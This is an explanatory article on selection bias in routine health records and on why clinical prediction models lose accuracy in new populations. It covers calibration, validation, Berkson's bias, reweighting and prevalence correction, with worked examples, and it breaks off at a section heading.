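# Selection bias in routine clinical data and why medical prediction models fail in new populations

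## Routine clinical data, risk models and the patients they are meant for

A clinical prediction model, or risk model, uses facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and laboratory results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Doctors use that probability to decide whom to test, treat or refer. Developers train many of these models on records that hospitals and insurers keep for care and billing. The patients in these records often differ from those the doctors later assess, so a model that did well in testing can give them wrong risks. Statisticians call the underlying problem selection bias, which is error that arises when a person's inclusion in the data depends on factors related to the predictors or the outcome.

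Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for predicting the course of covid-19, but find that very few prediction models reach routine practice. They attribute this partly to developers often failing to test a model fairly on the kind of patients it is meant for. Newer methods have not solved this problem. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, review methods from simple risk scores to AI agents and still list weaker performance in new populations and institutions among the field's familiar problems.

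### Records made for care and billing

Routine clinical data are records made for care, administration or billing and later reused to train a model. *The REporting of studies Conducted using Observational Routinely-collected health Data (RECORD) Statement*, a guideline for researchers, has the standard definition: data "obtained for administrative and clinical purposes without specific a priori research goals". Electronic health records hold diagnoses, prescriptions, vital signs, test results and doctors' notes. Claims are the bills that clinics and pharmacies send to insurers, with a code for each diagnosis and procedure. Imaging archives store X-rays and scans, usually with details of the machine and the order.

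What routine clinical data contain depends on why they were collected. The US drug regulator's guidance *Real-World Data* (FDA, 2024) warns that because claims exist to support payment, they may reflect a patient's disease poorly or not at all. A health record covers only the care that one hospital system delivered, so care at a clinic across town may be missing.

Researchers use these data anyway because the datasets are large and cheap. A prospective study has to pay for recruitment and follow-up, whereas the records already exist. According to *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions*, a PubMed search finds fewer than 6,000 publications on electronic health records for 2014 and more than 10,000 for 2024.

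Routine clinical records have no sampling plan. In a designed study, the investigators define a population, fix a rule for drawing people from it, and measure the same things on everyone at set times. People enter routine records because they fall ill, are referred or live nearby, and a test result exists only because a clinician ordered the test. Some sources come closer to full coverage than others. *Selection Bias in Real-World Data Studies Used to Support Health Technology Assessments* contrasts the records of a few treatment centres with claims from a region that has a single public insurer, which can include everyone in the region with a given condition.

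Volunteer research cohorts are also selected, because people join only if they meet the entry criteria and agree to take part. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) describe the large British cohort UK Biobank as highly selective because it recruited only people aged 40 to 69.

The choice of patients can change the measured risk of disease even within a single set of records. Khurshid, Reeder and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort design and natural language processing to reduce bias*, drew two samples from the records of Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Massachusetts. The first, of 198,184 people, imitated a designed cohort by requiring regular visits to a primary care doctor. The second, a convenience sample of 340,226, included anyone with enough data to calculate an established risk score for heart attack and stroke. Over ten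 years, 8.0% of the primary care sample had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 10.6% of the convenience sample. Diagnoses in the convenience sample also jumped soon after follow-up began, as one would expect if many people had come to the hospital because something was already wrong.

### Building a model

In a hypothetical regional hospital, 30% of patients have diabetes. The hospital's analysts want a model that estimates the probability that an adult has diabetes, so that a clinic can decide whom to send for a blood test.

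Analysts first choose the patients, for example all adults with a visit in the past five years. They then fix the prediction time, which is when a doctor would want the prediction. In this example, it is the start of the visit. The predictors must be available by then. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model for use before surgery, which cannot include anything measured during or after the operation. Analysts also need an outcome, which in routine data is typically a recorded diagnosis.

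Fitting comes next. In logistic regression, the traditional method, the model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × body mass index + …

where p is the predicted risk. The software picks the numbers b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on that make the predicted risks agree as closely as possible with the outcomes in the training sample. A neural network replaces the sum on the right with something far more flexible, but its output is still a probability.

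To turn a predicted probability into a decision, a clinic needs a threshold above which it acts. Choosing the threshold requires a judgement about harms, because a clinic that acts at a risk of 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. Analysts test the model on patients they did not use to fit it, often a random 30% of the same records.

### Measuring performance

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the usual measures to the ADNEX model, using data from 894 women with an ovarian tumour. ADNEX estimates before surgery the probability that the tumour is malignant. At a threshold of 10%, the counts were as follows.

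| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk 10% or more) | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, here 414 of 434 (95%). *Specificity* is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 296 of 460 (64%). *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 414 of 578 (72%). A doctor seeing a flagged patient needs the PPV, because nobody yet knows whether the tumour is malignant. PPV also depends on how common the disease is.

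*Discrimination* is measured without a threshold, usually by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose a model gives two patients with diabetes risks of 80% and 40%, and three patients without it risks of 50%, 20% and 10%. Pairing each patient who has diabetes with each who doesn't makes six pairs. The patient with diabetes has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1, while ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91.

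*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies: of patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should have the outcome. The simplest check is the expected-to-observed ratio, which divides the sum of the predicted risks by the number of actual cases. In the five-patient example the risks add up to 2.0 and two patients have diabetes, so the ratio is 1. For ADNEX, the risks added up to about 353 malignant tumours where there were 434, a ratio of 0.81; the model underestimated risk on average. (Many papers print the inverse, here 1.23.)

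The expected-to-observed ratio can be close to 1 even when a model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones. The *calibration slope* detects this. To calculate it, an analyst fits a second logistic regression on the test patients, with the log odds of the predicted risk, log(p / (1 − p)), as its only predictor. The slope is the coefficient of that predictor, ideally 1. If patients with predicted risks of 90% and 10% have the disease 75% and 25% of the time, the slope is 0.5, which means the predictions are too extreme. Riley and colleagues found a milder case when they tested a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The ratio was almost perfect at 0.99, but the slope was 0.72 because the model overestimated risks above about 20%.

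### Good ranking, wrong risks

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether the risks are all too high or all too low. Halving every risk in the five-patient example leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but lowers the expected number of cases from two to one. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

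Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a comparison of two scores for ten-year cardiovascular risk in two million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and good calibration. A version of the Framingham score ranked patients marginally better, with an AUROC of 0.776, but overestimated their risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206. Choosing between the scores by AUROC alone would therefore nearly double the number of men offered treatment.

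The Massachusetts experiment, which applied the same scores to different patients, also shows that predicted risks can become less accurate even when a score ranks patients equally well. The heart attack and stroke score has four versions, by sex and race. Their discrimination was nearly identical in the two samples, at 0.724 to 0.768 among patients with regular primary care and 0.727 to 0.770 in the convenience sample. But the average gap between predicted and observed risk was larger in the convenience sample, at 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.2 to 3.0 in the primary care sample.

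A poorly calibrated model can still be useful. In the heart attack example, the errors occurred at high predicted risks, where doctors would probably treat the patient as high-risk anyway. Calibration was very good between 5% and 10%, where the predicted risk might change a decision. But developers have to check calibration to know this, and many do not. Calibration is the performance measure most often missing from studies of machine learning models, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery.

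### Why a held-out test says little about other places

Testing on held-out patients from the same source is a form of *internal validation*. It guards against overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of its training sample. When Collins and colleagues fitted models to small subsets of a trial dataset and tested them on the same patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 in the full data. They prefer repeated resampling to a single random split, but both methods measure performance only in the population that the development data represent.

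A random split of the records gives both parts the same mix of patients, the same share with the disease, the same machines and the same coding habits. Neither part includes people who are missing from the records. Collins and colleagues therefore object to calling the held-out part "independent". The expected-to-observed ratio is especially uninformative, since a model fitted to a group with 30% diabetes will predict an average risk of about 30%, and about 30% of a random portion of that group will have diabetes.

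*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network for detecting hip fracture on X-rays that reached an AUROC of 0.78 on 5,970 held-out images. The AUROC dropped to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases with similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls. It dropped to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched the cases on things like scanner model and the priority of the order. Much of the model's apparent skill came from clues about how the hospitals had handled the patients, and the held-out test missed this because the training and test images contained the same clues.

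*External validation* tests the finished model on patients from a place or source that its developers did not use. It is a much better guide, but a single success shows only how the model performed in one group of patients at one time. The same 2023 paper reports on a model for death in hospital from covid-19, tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its pooled AUROC was a respectable 0.77. In a new cohort, though, one should expect an AUROC anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and a predicted number of deaths from about half to more than four times the true number.

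### The hospital and its target population

Suppose the regional hospital's analysts want doctors to use the diabetes model on all adults in the surrounding area, 10% of whom have diabetes. Those adults are the target population. The figures are realistic. In Massachusetts, 11.2% of the full primary care cohort had diabetes. A gap of this size is not unusual either. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres.

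Let X be a patient's predictors and Y the outcome (1 with diabetes, 0 without), with S = 1 for people in the records. The training sample comes from the distribution P(X,Y|S=1), which describes how often each combination of predictors and outcome occurs among people in the records. The target distribution, P(X,Y), describes the same thing among everyone in the area. The fitted model estimates P(Y=1|X,S=1), the risk given the predictors for people in the records, and the held-out test checks that same quantity. But doctors need P(Y=1|X), the risk given the predictors for everyone in the area.

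If being in the records were unrelated to X and Y, the two distributions would be equal and selection would do no harm. Here it is clearly related to Y. Suppose the area has 10,000 adults, 1,000 of them with diabetes, and the hospital has records for 1,000 adults, 300 of them with diabetes. The records then include 30% of the people with diabetes (300 of 1,000) but only 7.8% of those without it (700 of 9,000). As *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) points out, a model trained on such data has no information about the people left out.

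Any difference between the joint distribution of predictors and outcome in training and in use is a *dataset shift*. It can take several forms, alone or together:

- In a prevalence shift, P(Y) differs but P(X|Y), the pattern of signs among people with the disease and among people without it, stays the same.
- In a shift of case mix, P(X) differs, for example because hospital patients are older and sicker.
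- The risk itself, P(Y|X), can differ between patients with identical predictors in two places.
- Local practice can change how clinicians measure or record X.
- The Y in the records can be a diagnosis code that does not match the disease.

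## How patients come to be in a hospital's records

The regional hospital has records for 30% of the area's adults with diabetes but only 7.8% of those without it. These percentages are the unintended result of a series of decisions by patients, doctors, insurers and, finally, the analysts who assemble the training sample. To enter the sample, an adult has to live within reach of the hospital, have insurance it accepts, decide to seek care, get a referral if the clinic requires one, have the relevant tests, and stay in the system. The analysts then drop anyone with too little data.

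Modest differences at each step become large ones because the chances multiply. Suppose there are four steps, and an adult with diabetes has a 74% chance of passing each, compared with 53% for an adult without it. The chance of passing all four is about 30% (0.74⁴) for the adult with diabetes and 8% (0.53⁴) for the adult without it.

### Getting to the hospital

Where people live determines which hospitals they can use, but a hospital is rarely the only one in its area. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* lists an organisation's reputation and the number of nearby competitors among the factors that affect how complete its records are.

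Insurance matters most in countries without universal coverage. Kundu, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data*, list insurance and the habit of seeking care among the factors that determine who appears in American health records. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, treat a single hospital's patients as a sample of the US population, selected by factors such as income, education and disability. One of their datasets is MIMIC-IV, a set of Boston hospital records that machine learning researchers use heavily. Liu and colleagues treated age, type of insurance and first language as likely causes of selection when they compared these patients with a national research cohort.

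Illness also affects who appears in the records. People who feel well have little reason to see a doctor, so any project that relies on health records has already selected its patients by their use of care, as *Healthcare utilization is a collider* points out. Referral selects among these patients again, which probably explains much of why malignant tumours were more common at the oncology centres in the ovarian tumour study.

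Testing depends on suspicion. Conderino (2023), in *Using Electronic Health Record Data for Public Health Surveillance of Diabetes*, gives the example of obese patients, whose doctors may be more likely to order the blood test for diabetes. Frequent visitors also have more opportunities to receive a diagnosis. (A patient with diabetes who never has the test will count as healthy, which is a fault in the recorded outcome and not in the choice of patients.)

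Some datasets also require patients' consent. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication* compares participants in a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which links blood samples to health records, with the health system's other patients. People who got their primary care at UCLA had 8.44 times the odds of taking part. A model using only the health records distinguished participants from non-participants with an AUROC of 0.85, so participants were far from a random subset even of the hospital's own patients.

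### Staying, returning and being measured

*A general framework for selection bias due to missing data* (Haneuse, Arterburn and Daniels, 2016) proposes that researchers first describe the data an ideal study would have collected. They then ask which of those data are in the records and why, treating each decision that affects whether data are recorded as a separate mechanism with its own causes.

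One example is a study of antidepressants and weight at Group Health, an insurer that also provided care to about 600,000 members in Washington and Idaho. The researchers wanted to know how much weight patients had gained or lost two years after starting treatment. They found 9,704 eligible adults. Ideally, they would have had each person's weight at the start and at 24 months, but the records had both for only a quarter of them.

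| Requirement | Patients remaining | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 9,704 | |
| Weight recorded at the start | 8,631 | 89% |
| Still enrolled at 24 months | 6,570 | 76% |
| Visit within 30 days of the 24-month mark | 3,688 | 56% |
| Weight recorded in that period | 2,408 | 65% |

The same characteristic can raise the odds of having data at one step and lower them at another. Compared with patients on fluoxetine, patients on paroxetine had 1.27 times the odds of staying enrolled and 1.19 times the odds of a visit, but only 0.83 times the odds of having their weight recorded once they came. An analysis that treats all the steps as one gives an odds ratio of 1.09, so the drug would appear to have little effect on who has complete data. Patients on mirtazapine were about as likely as those on fluoxetine to stay enrolled (odds ratio 0.94) but had 1.54 times the odds of a recorded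 weight, perhaps because their doctors were watching for weight gain.

Modelling the steps of selection separately can remove bias that a single-step correction misses. In one simulation by Haneuse and colleagues, selection biased an estimate by 36%. A correction that modelled selection as a single step left the bias at 39%, whereas one that modelled two steps separately cut it to 2% but doubled the standard error. In a second simulation, the single-step correction worked fairly well, reducing the bias from 21% to 7%. Haneuse and colleagues warn against adding steps that the data cannot support.

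For the diabetes model, the ideal study would give every adult in the area a blood test at a fixed time. The hospital's analysts can list the reasons their records differ from that study's data, but they know less than Group Health, which, as an insurer, knew who had left. When a patient stops coming to an ordinary hospital, the analysts usually can't tell whether that person moved away, changed insurer or felt fine.

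### The "enough data" filter

Analysts make the last selection. A model needs values for its predictors, so they commonly require patients to have a minimum number of visits, laboratory results or prescriptions. Such a rule can exclude a large share of patients. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, cite a study of cardiovascular risk in which only 59.7% of 122,270 otherwise eligible patients had sufficient data.

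Rusanov and colleagues wanted to know whether patients with enough recorded data to be included in a study are sicker than other patients. A measure of health based on recorded diagnoses would depend on how much data a patient had, so they used the physical status class that an anaesthetist assigns before a procedure, partly from examining the patient. Class 1 is a normal healthy patient and class 4 is one with severe disease that is a constant threat to life. They excluded classes 5 and 6, which are for dying and brain-dead patients. For 10,000 anaesthesia patients at Columbia University's medical centre and two affiliated hospitals, they counted the days with laboratory results and the days with medication orders in the preceding year.

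After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission, class 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. The ratios rose steadily with illness. Class 2 patients had 1.47 times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients, and class 3 patients had 3.38 times as many. A quarter of all patients had no laboratory results and more than half had no medication orders, so requiring even one laboratory result or medication order would exclude many people.

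The raw averages for days with laboratory results were closer together, at 9.4 for class 4 and 2.9 for class 1, probably because the sample included 1,802 women in uncomplicated labour and living organ donors. Nearly all were healthy, but their routine care involves a lot of testing, and they averaged 6.5 days with results, compared with 3.4 for everyone else. Filtering on laboratory data would therefore favour very sick and pregnant patients, who are unlikely to represent the population a diabetes model is meant for. All of these patients were having anaesthesia, mostly at a large referral centre, so the ratios may differ elsewhere.

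Some filters select healthier people. A rule that requires routine visits favours people who go for check-ups, and in the Massachusetts records the sample with regular primary care was the healthier one. Requiring many test results instead favours people whose doctors are worried about them.

### What selection does to a predicted risk

The effect of all this on a model follows from the definition of conditional probability. As before, X stands for the predictors, Y for the outcome, and S = 1 for being in the records. Among people with the same X, there are two ways to write the probability of having outcome Y and also being in the records:

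P(Y, S=1|X) = P(Y|X) · P(S=1|X,Y)

P(Y, S=1|X) = P(S=1|X) · P(Y|X,S=1)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and dividing by P(S=1|X) gives

P(Y|X,S=1) = P(Y|X) · P(S=1|X,Y) / P(S=1|X)

The risk that the model learns equals the risk that doctors need multiplied by a distortion factor. The factor is 1 when people with the same predictors are equally likely to be in the records whether or not they have the disease, or in notation, when P(S=1|X,Y) = P(S=1|X).

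Selection that depends only on predictors in the model does not bias the risks the model learns, even if the sample differs greatly from the population. Suppose an area has 10,000 adults. Of these, 2,000 are older people with obesity, 42% of whom have diabetes, and 2% of the other 8,000 have it. That makes 840 plus 160 cases, or 10% overall. The hospital has records for 35% of the high-risk group and 3.75% of the rest, and within each group, people with and without diabetes are equally likely to have a record. Its records then cover 700 high-risk people, 294 of them with diabetes, and 300 others, 6 of them with diabetes. Prevalence in the records is 30%, three times the true figure, but a model that includes age and obesity will still learn the correct risks of 42% and 2%.

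Now suppose the hospital reaches the same 30% because it has records for 30% of people with diabetes and 7.8% of people without it, whatever their age or weight. The model will learn a risk of 74% for the high-risk group and 7% for the rest. The analysts could not detect the error from the file alone, because they would need data on people who are not in it.

Even in the harmless case, the model has to be flexible enough to fit the true pattern, and the records have to include some patients of every kind. If the hospital has no patients under 30, the model's risk estimates for people in their twenties are extrapolated from older patients.

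Selection can also depend on the outcome indirectly, through a shared cause that the model leaves out. Suppose adults whose parents had diabetes are more likely to go for a check-up, and the model does not include family history. Among people of the same age and weight, those with diabetes more often have an affected parent, so they are more likely to be in the records, even if the disease never prompted a visit. Adding family history to the model would remove this distortion. Income or trust in doctors can have the same effect, but hospitals seldom record either.

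Kundu and colleagues work out what this means for logistic regression. If the usual model holds in the population, then among people in the records

log odds of disease = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + log r(X)

where r(X) is the chance of being in the records for a person with the disease and predictors X, divided by the chance for a person without the disease and with the same predictors. When the hospital has records for 30% of one group and 7.8% of the other, r is 3.86 for everybody. The software adds its logarithm to the constant b₀ and gets every other coefficient right. When r varies with a predictor, that predictor's coefficient absorbs the variation and comes out wrong.

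Four causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing influences another, show which coefficients are at risk. In all four, the disease itself affects whether a patient enters the records.

- If no predictor affects selection, only the constant is wrong.
- If one predictor affects selection through something outside the model, its own coefficient is biased too. Age could do this in the United States, because most people get public insurance at 65.
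- If another predictor also affects selection directly, as when doctors refer patients because of their weight, both coefficients are biased.
- If the disease also changes the outside factor, for example by costing someone a job and the insurance that came with it, the bias tends to be larger.

Removing the direct arrow from disease to selection makes the learned risks correct in every case except the last, where disease still affects selection through insurance.

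### Berkson's bias

Selection can also create an association between two unrelated conditions. The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson described this in 1946, using hospital patients. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 people have diabetes and 10% have gallstones, independently, so 100 people have both. The hospital admits 2% of people with neither condition, 10% of people with one, and 19% of people with both, which is the chance of admission if each condition independently has a 10% chance of leading to it.

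| | People | Chance of admission | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes and gallstones | 100 | 19% | 19 |
| Diabetes only | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| Gallstones only | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 2% | 162 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 361 |

Of the 361 people admitted, 109 (30%) have diabetes and 109 have gallstones. Diabetes is present in 19 of the 109 people with gallstones (17%) and 90 of the 252 without them (36%). In the population, the rate is 10% in both groups. A model trained on these admissions would predict a lower risk of diabetes for people with gallstones.

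Every hospital patient was admitted for some reason. If a patient has gallstones, that may fully explain the admission. If not, something else must explain it, and diabetes is a good candidate. Epidemiologists call admission a *collider* here because arrows from both conditions point to it in a causal diagram.

The ratio r(X) gives the same answer. For people with gallstones, diabetes raises the chance of admission from 10% to 19%, so r is 1.9. For people without gallstones, it raises the chance from 2% to 10%, so r is 5. Multiplying the population odds of diabetes, 1 to 9, by these ratios gives diabetes rates of 17% and 36% among admitted patients. If the hospital admitted 50% of people with both conditions, r would be 5 in both groups and the false association would disappear, though the model would still overestimate everyone's risk. Above 50%, gallstones would appear to cause diabetes.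 Even the direction of the error is therefore hard to guess without knowing the admission chances.

More data would not help. With ten million people instead of ten thousand, the percentages would still be 17% and 36%, but with much narrower confidence intervals.

Berkson's bias is easy to demonstrate with invented numbers, but it can also be large in practice. Ueland, Basnet and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias*, found a clear case in the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They compared patients with and without a tear in the rotator cuff, a group of tendons in the shoulder. When they drew the comparison patients from the records without requiring a scan, type 1 diabetes was associated with more tears (odds ratio 1.78). When they required a shoulder scan for everyone, to be sure who had a tear, the odds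 ratio was 0.75, and diabetes seemed to protect against tears.

People get shoulder scans because their shoulders hurt, and Ueland and colleagues argue that diabetes is associated with other painful shoulder conditions. In the scanned comparison group, 54% had a previous shoulder injury, compared with 7% of the unscanned group. About 4% of the scanned group had type 1 diabetes, compared with 1% of the unscanned group and roughly 1% of Americans.

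Whether 0.75 is an error depends on the target population. It may be the right number for a radiologist who sees only patients with a scan, just as 17% and 36% are right for patients already admitted to the hospital. The error comes from applying a model trained on people who passed a selection step to people who have not reached that step. A primary care doctor would make this error by using the model to decide whom to send for a scan.

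The Vanderbilt data also show that whether a patient's record is complete can depend on the outcome. Body mass index was available for 66% of one group of patients with tears but only 36% of the comparison patients. Analysts who dropped everyone without it would multiply the odds of a tear in their dataset by about 1.8.

### Who is in the training data

Amit Kaushal, Russ Altman and Curt Langlotz at Stanford examined where the patients came from in five years of papers that trained neural networks for diagnosis. According to Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020), 71% of the US studies with an identifiable location used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60% used patients from those states only. California appears in 22 of 56 studies, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14. No other state appears in more than five, and 34 states do not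 appear (Stanford HAI, 2020).

Patient data are also unevenly distributed across countries. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, published in 2026, examined 164 studies that gave a location. High-income countries supplied 62.2% of the patient cohorts, upper-middle-income countries supplied 32.9%, and low-income countries supplied none. China alone supplied 28.7% and the United States 18.9%. Public image collections are similarly skewed. About 75% of the abdominal CT datasets in a 2026 review, *State of abdominal CT datasets*, come from the United States, Canada and Europe.

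Studies often do not report their patients' age, sex or race, so readers cannot tell how well the data represent other populations. Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) reviewed 164 studies that developed machine learning models from health records, and found that 64% did not report patients' race or ethnicity. Otokiti, Shih and Williams (2025), in *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, reviewed 390 clinical AI studies from around the world, and found that 84% did not report race and 31% did not report gender. Omissions were less common in the American studies, at 44% for race and 23% for gender. The two reviews covered different kinds of studies in different countries, so the rise from 64% to 84% does not mean that reporting got worse.

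Where demographic data are available, they show a skew towards white patients and men. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (2025) examined the participants used to develop 374 clinical decision instruments, the scores and rules that doctors use to guide decisions. White people were over-represented and Latino people under-represented relative to the US population, and 65% of the instruments had more male than female participants. Some of this imbalance may be legitimate, since an instrument for a disease that mostly affects men should be developed mostly with data from men.

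These counts don't measure how well the models work. Under the selection formula, a model trained only on Californians gives correct risks in Texas if Californians and Texans with the same predictor values have the same risk. Altman doubts that they do, because geography "correlates to a zillion things relative to health", including diet, weather and pollution. Few models include any of those as predictors.

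### Weighting the records back towards the population

If analysts knew each person's chance of being in the records, they could undo the selection with *inverse probability weighting*, which counts each person in the records as 1/p people, where p is that chance. In the gallstone example, each admitted patient with neither condition would count as 50 people (1/0.02), each patient with one condition as 10, and each patient with both as 5.3. The 361 patients would then stand for 8,100, 900, 900 and 100 people, as in the population, and the association between gallstones and diabetes would disappear.

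Real hospitals don't know these chances and must estimate them by comparing their patients with an outside survey or census. *To weight or not to weight* (Salvatore, Kundu and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach in three biobanks linked to health records. All of Us is a US national programme that deliberately recruits groups underrepresented in medical research. The Michigan Genomics Initiative recruits mainly people with appointments for procedures that need anaesthesia. UK Biobank invited about nine million people by post, and just over 500,000 joined. The researchers weighted the American biobanks to resemble the US adult population in a national health survey, and used existing census-based weights for the British one.

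Weighting lowered the prevalence of most diagnoses in the American biobanks. The median ratio of weighted to unweighted prevalence was 0.82 in All of Us and 0.61 in the hospital-based Michigan sample, which selection had made look much sicker than the population. The ratio was 1.06 in UK Biobank, where selection had made the sample look slightly healthier than the population. This fits the known tendency of healthier people to volunteer.

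Weighting had a less consistent effect on associations. National statistics suggest that women have about 0.66 to 0.76 times the odds of colorectal cancer that men have. In the Michigan data, this odds ratio was 0.85 before weighting and 0.80 or 0.71 after, depending on the method, though the weighted estimates had wide margins of error. The UK Biobank estimate was already within the national range, at 0.68, and stayed there. The All of Us estimate moved further from the range, from 0.91 to 0.95, which Salvatore and colleagues attribute to the association differing widely across racial and ethnic groups.

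Diabetes shows how much the effect of weighting depends on the variables used to build the weights. In the Michigan biobank, 23.1% of participants had diabetes, compared with 8.0% in the national survey. Weighting lowered the biobank figure to 8.0%, but only because the researchers had used diabetes to build the weights. In All of Us, they used age, sex, race, income, education and similar factors, but not diabetes, and weighting lowered the prevalence only from 23.0% to 18.7%. Some of the remaining gap may come from definitions, since a single diagnosis code was enough to count as a case in the biobank, whereas the survey asked people about their health.

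Conderino found a similar result in the records of a large New York hospital system. Adjusting for demographic differences brought estimates of diabetes among young adults closer to those of a city health survey. But in simulations, the adjustment could fail when the data lacked a strong predictor of who enters the records. How ill people are is probably one of the strongest predictors for a hospital, and a table of residents by age, sex and race does not include it.

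## When the disease is more or less common than in the training data

Suppose 30% of the patients in the regional hospital's records have diabetes, compared with 10% of adults in the surrounding area. The patients with diabetes have the same mix of ages, weights and symptoms as people with diabetes elsewhere in the area, and the same is true of people without it. This is a prevalence shift, the easiest dataset shift to correct, because analysts need only one new number, the local prevalence.

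### What a flag is worth

The analysts pick a threshold at which the diabetes model's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. The results for every 1,000 people are as follows.

| | Hospital records | Target population |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged, with diabetes | 240 | 80 |
| People without diabetes | 700 | 900 |
| Flagged, without diabetes | 140 | 180 |
| PPV | 240 of 380 (63%) | 80 of 260 (31%) |

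Both columns use the same model and threshold. Sensitivity is calculated only from people with diabetes and specificity only from people without it, so neither depends on how common diabetes is. PPV does, because the flagged group includes people with and without diabetes. A flagged hospital patient probably has diabetes, but a flagged adult in the area probably does not. A negative result is more reassuring in the area, where 3% of unflagged adults have diabetes (20 of 740), than in the hospital, where 10% of unflagged patients do (60 of 620).

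Bayes' rule gives the general relationship, which is simplest in odds, p / (1 − p):

odds of disease if flagged = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × odds of disease before the test

Here the first factor is 0.8/0.2, or 4. At the hospital, the odds of disease are 3 to 7 before the test and 12 to 7 for a flagged patient, which is a probability of 63%. In the area, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31%. The calculation assumes that the model keeps its sensitivity and specificity wherever doctors use it. *Bayesian Youden index for algorithmic evaluation under class imbalance* compares this assumption to treating the model like a physical diagnostic test with fixed characteristics.

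When a disease is rare, even a model that ranks patients very well can have a very low PPV. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to detect early neoplasia (precancerous or early cancerous tissue) in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The winning model had an AUROC of 0.92. At 90% sensitivity, its PPV was 32% on the full test set, where about 12% of the images showed neoplasia. The organisers then resampled the images to have 100 normal ones for each one with neoplasia, the ratio they expected in routine surveillance. The PPV fell to 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each true one. Applying Bayes' rule to the result on the full test set gives nearly the same figure, 3.3%.

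The winning team had already adjusted its model's predicted risks for the 100-to-1 ratio. Such an adjustment can make the risks accurate, but it cannot improve the PPV at a given sensitivity, because the model still flags the same images. To raise the PPV, doctors need a better model or have to accept more missed cases.

### Correcting the predicted risks

Bayes' rule also applies to the risk of an individual patient with predictors X:

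P(Y=1|X) / P(Y=0|X) = [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

The left side is the patient's odds of disease. The first factor on the right, the *likelihood ratio*, compares how often people with and without the disease have these predictors. In a prevalence shift, this ratio is the same at the hospital and in the area. Writing the equation once for each place and dividing one by the other therefore cancels it, which leaves

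target odds = hospital odds × [π_T / (1 − π_T)] / [π_H / (1 − π_H)]

where π_H is the prevalence at the hospital and π_T the prevalence in the target population. In the running example, the correction factor is (1/9) / (3/7), or about 0.26. A patient with a 50% risk at the hospital has odds of 1. In the area, someone with the same predictors has odds of 0.26, which is a risk of 21%. A hospital risk of 80% becomes 51%, and one of 20% becomes 6%.

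In the earlier example, the model learned a diabetes risk of 74% for older people with obesity and 7% for everyone else, when the true risks were 42% and 2%. It would predict about 2,060 cases among the area's 10,000 adults, where there are 1,000. The correction multiplies each group's predicted odds by 0.26, which brings the two risks back to 42% and 2%.

In a logistic regression, the correction subtracts 1.35, the logarithm of 27/7, from the constant b₀. The same correction works for any model that outputs probabilities, as long as those probabilities were accurate at the training prevalence. Analysts don't need to retrain the model or see its inner workings.

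Analysts must correct either the risks or the threshold. If a clinic wants to order a blood test for everyone with a risk of at least 20%, it can correct the risks and keep the threshold at 20%, or leave the risks alone and test people whose hospital risk is at least 49%. If it does neither, it will test people whose true risk is as low as 6%.

### Why AUROC misses the error

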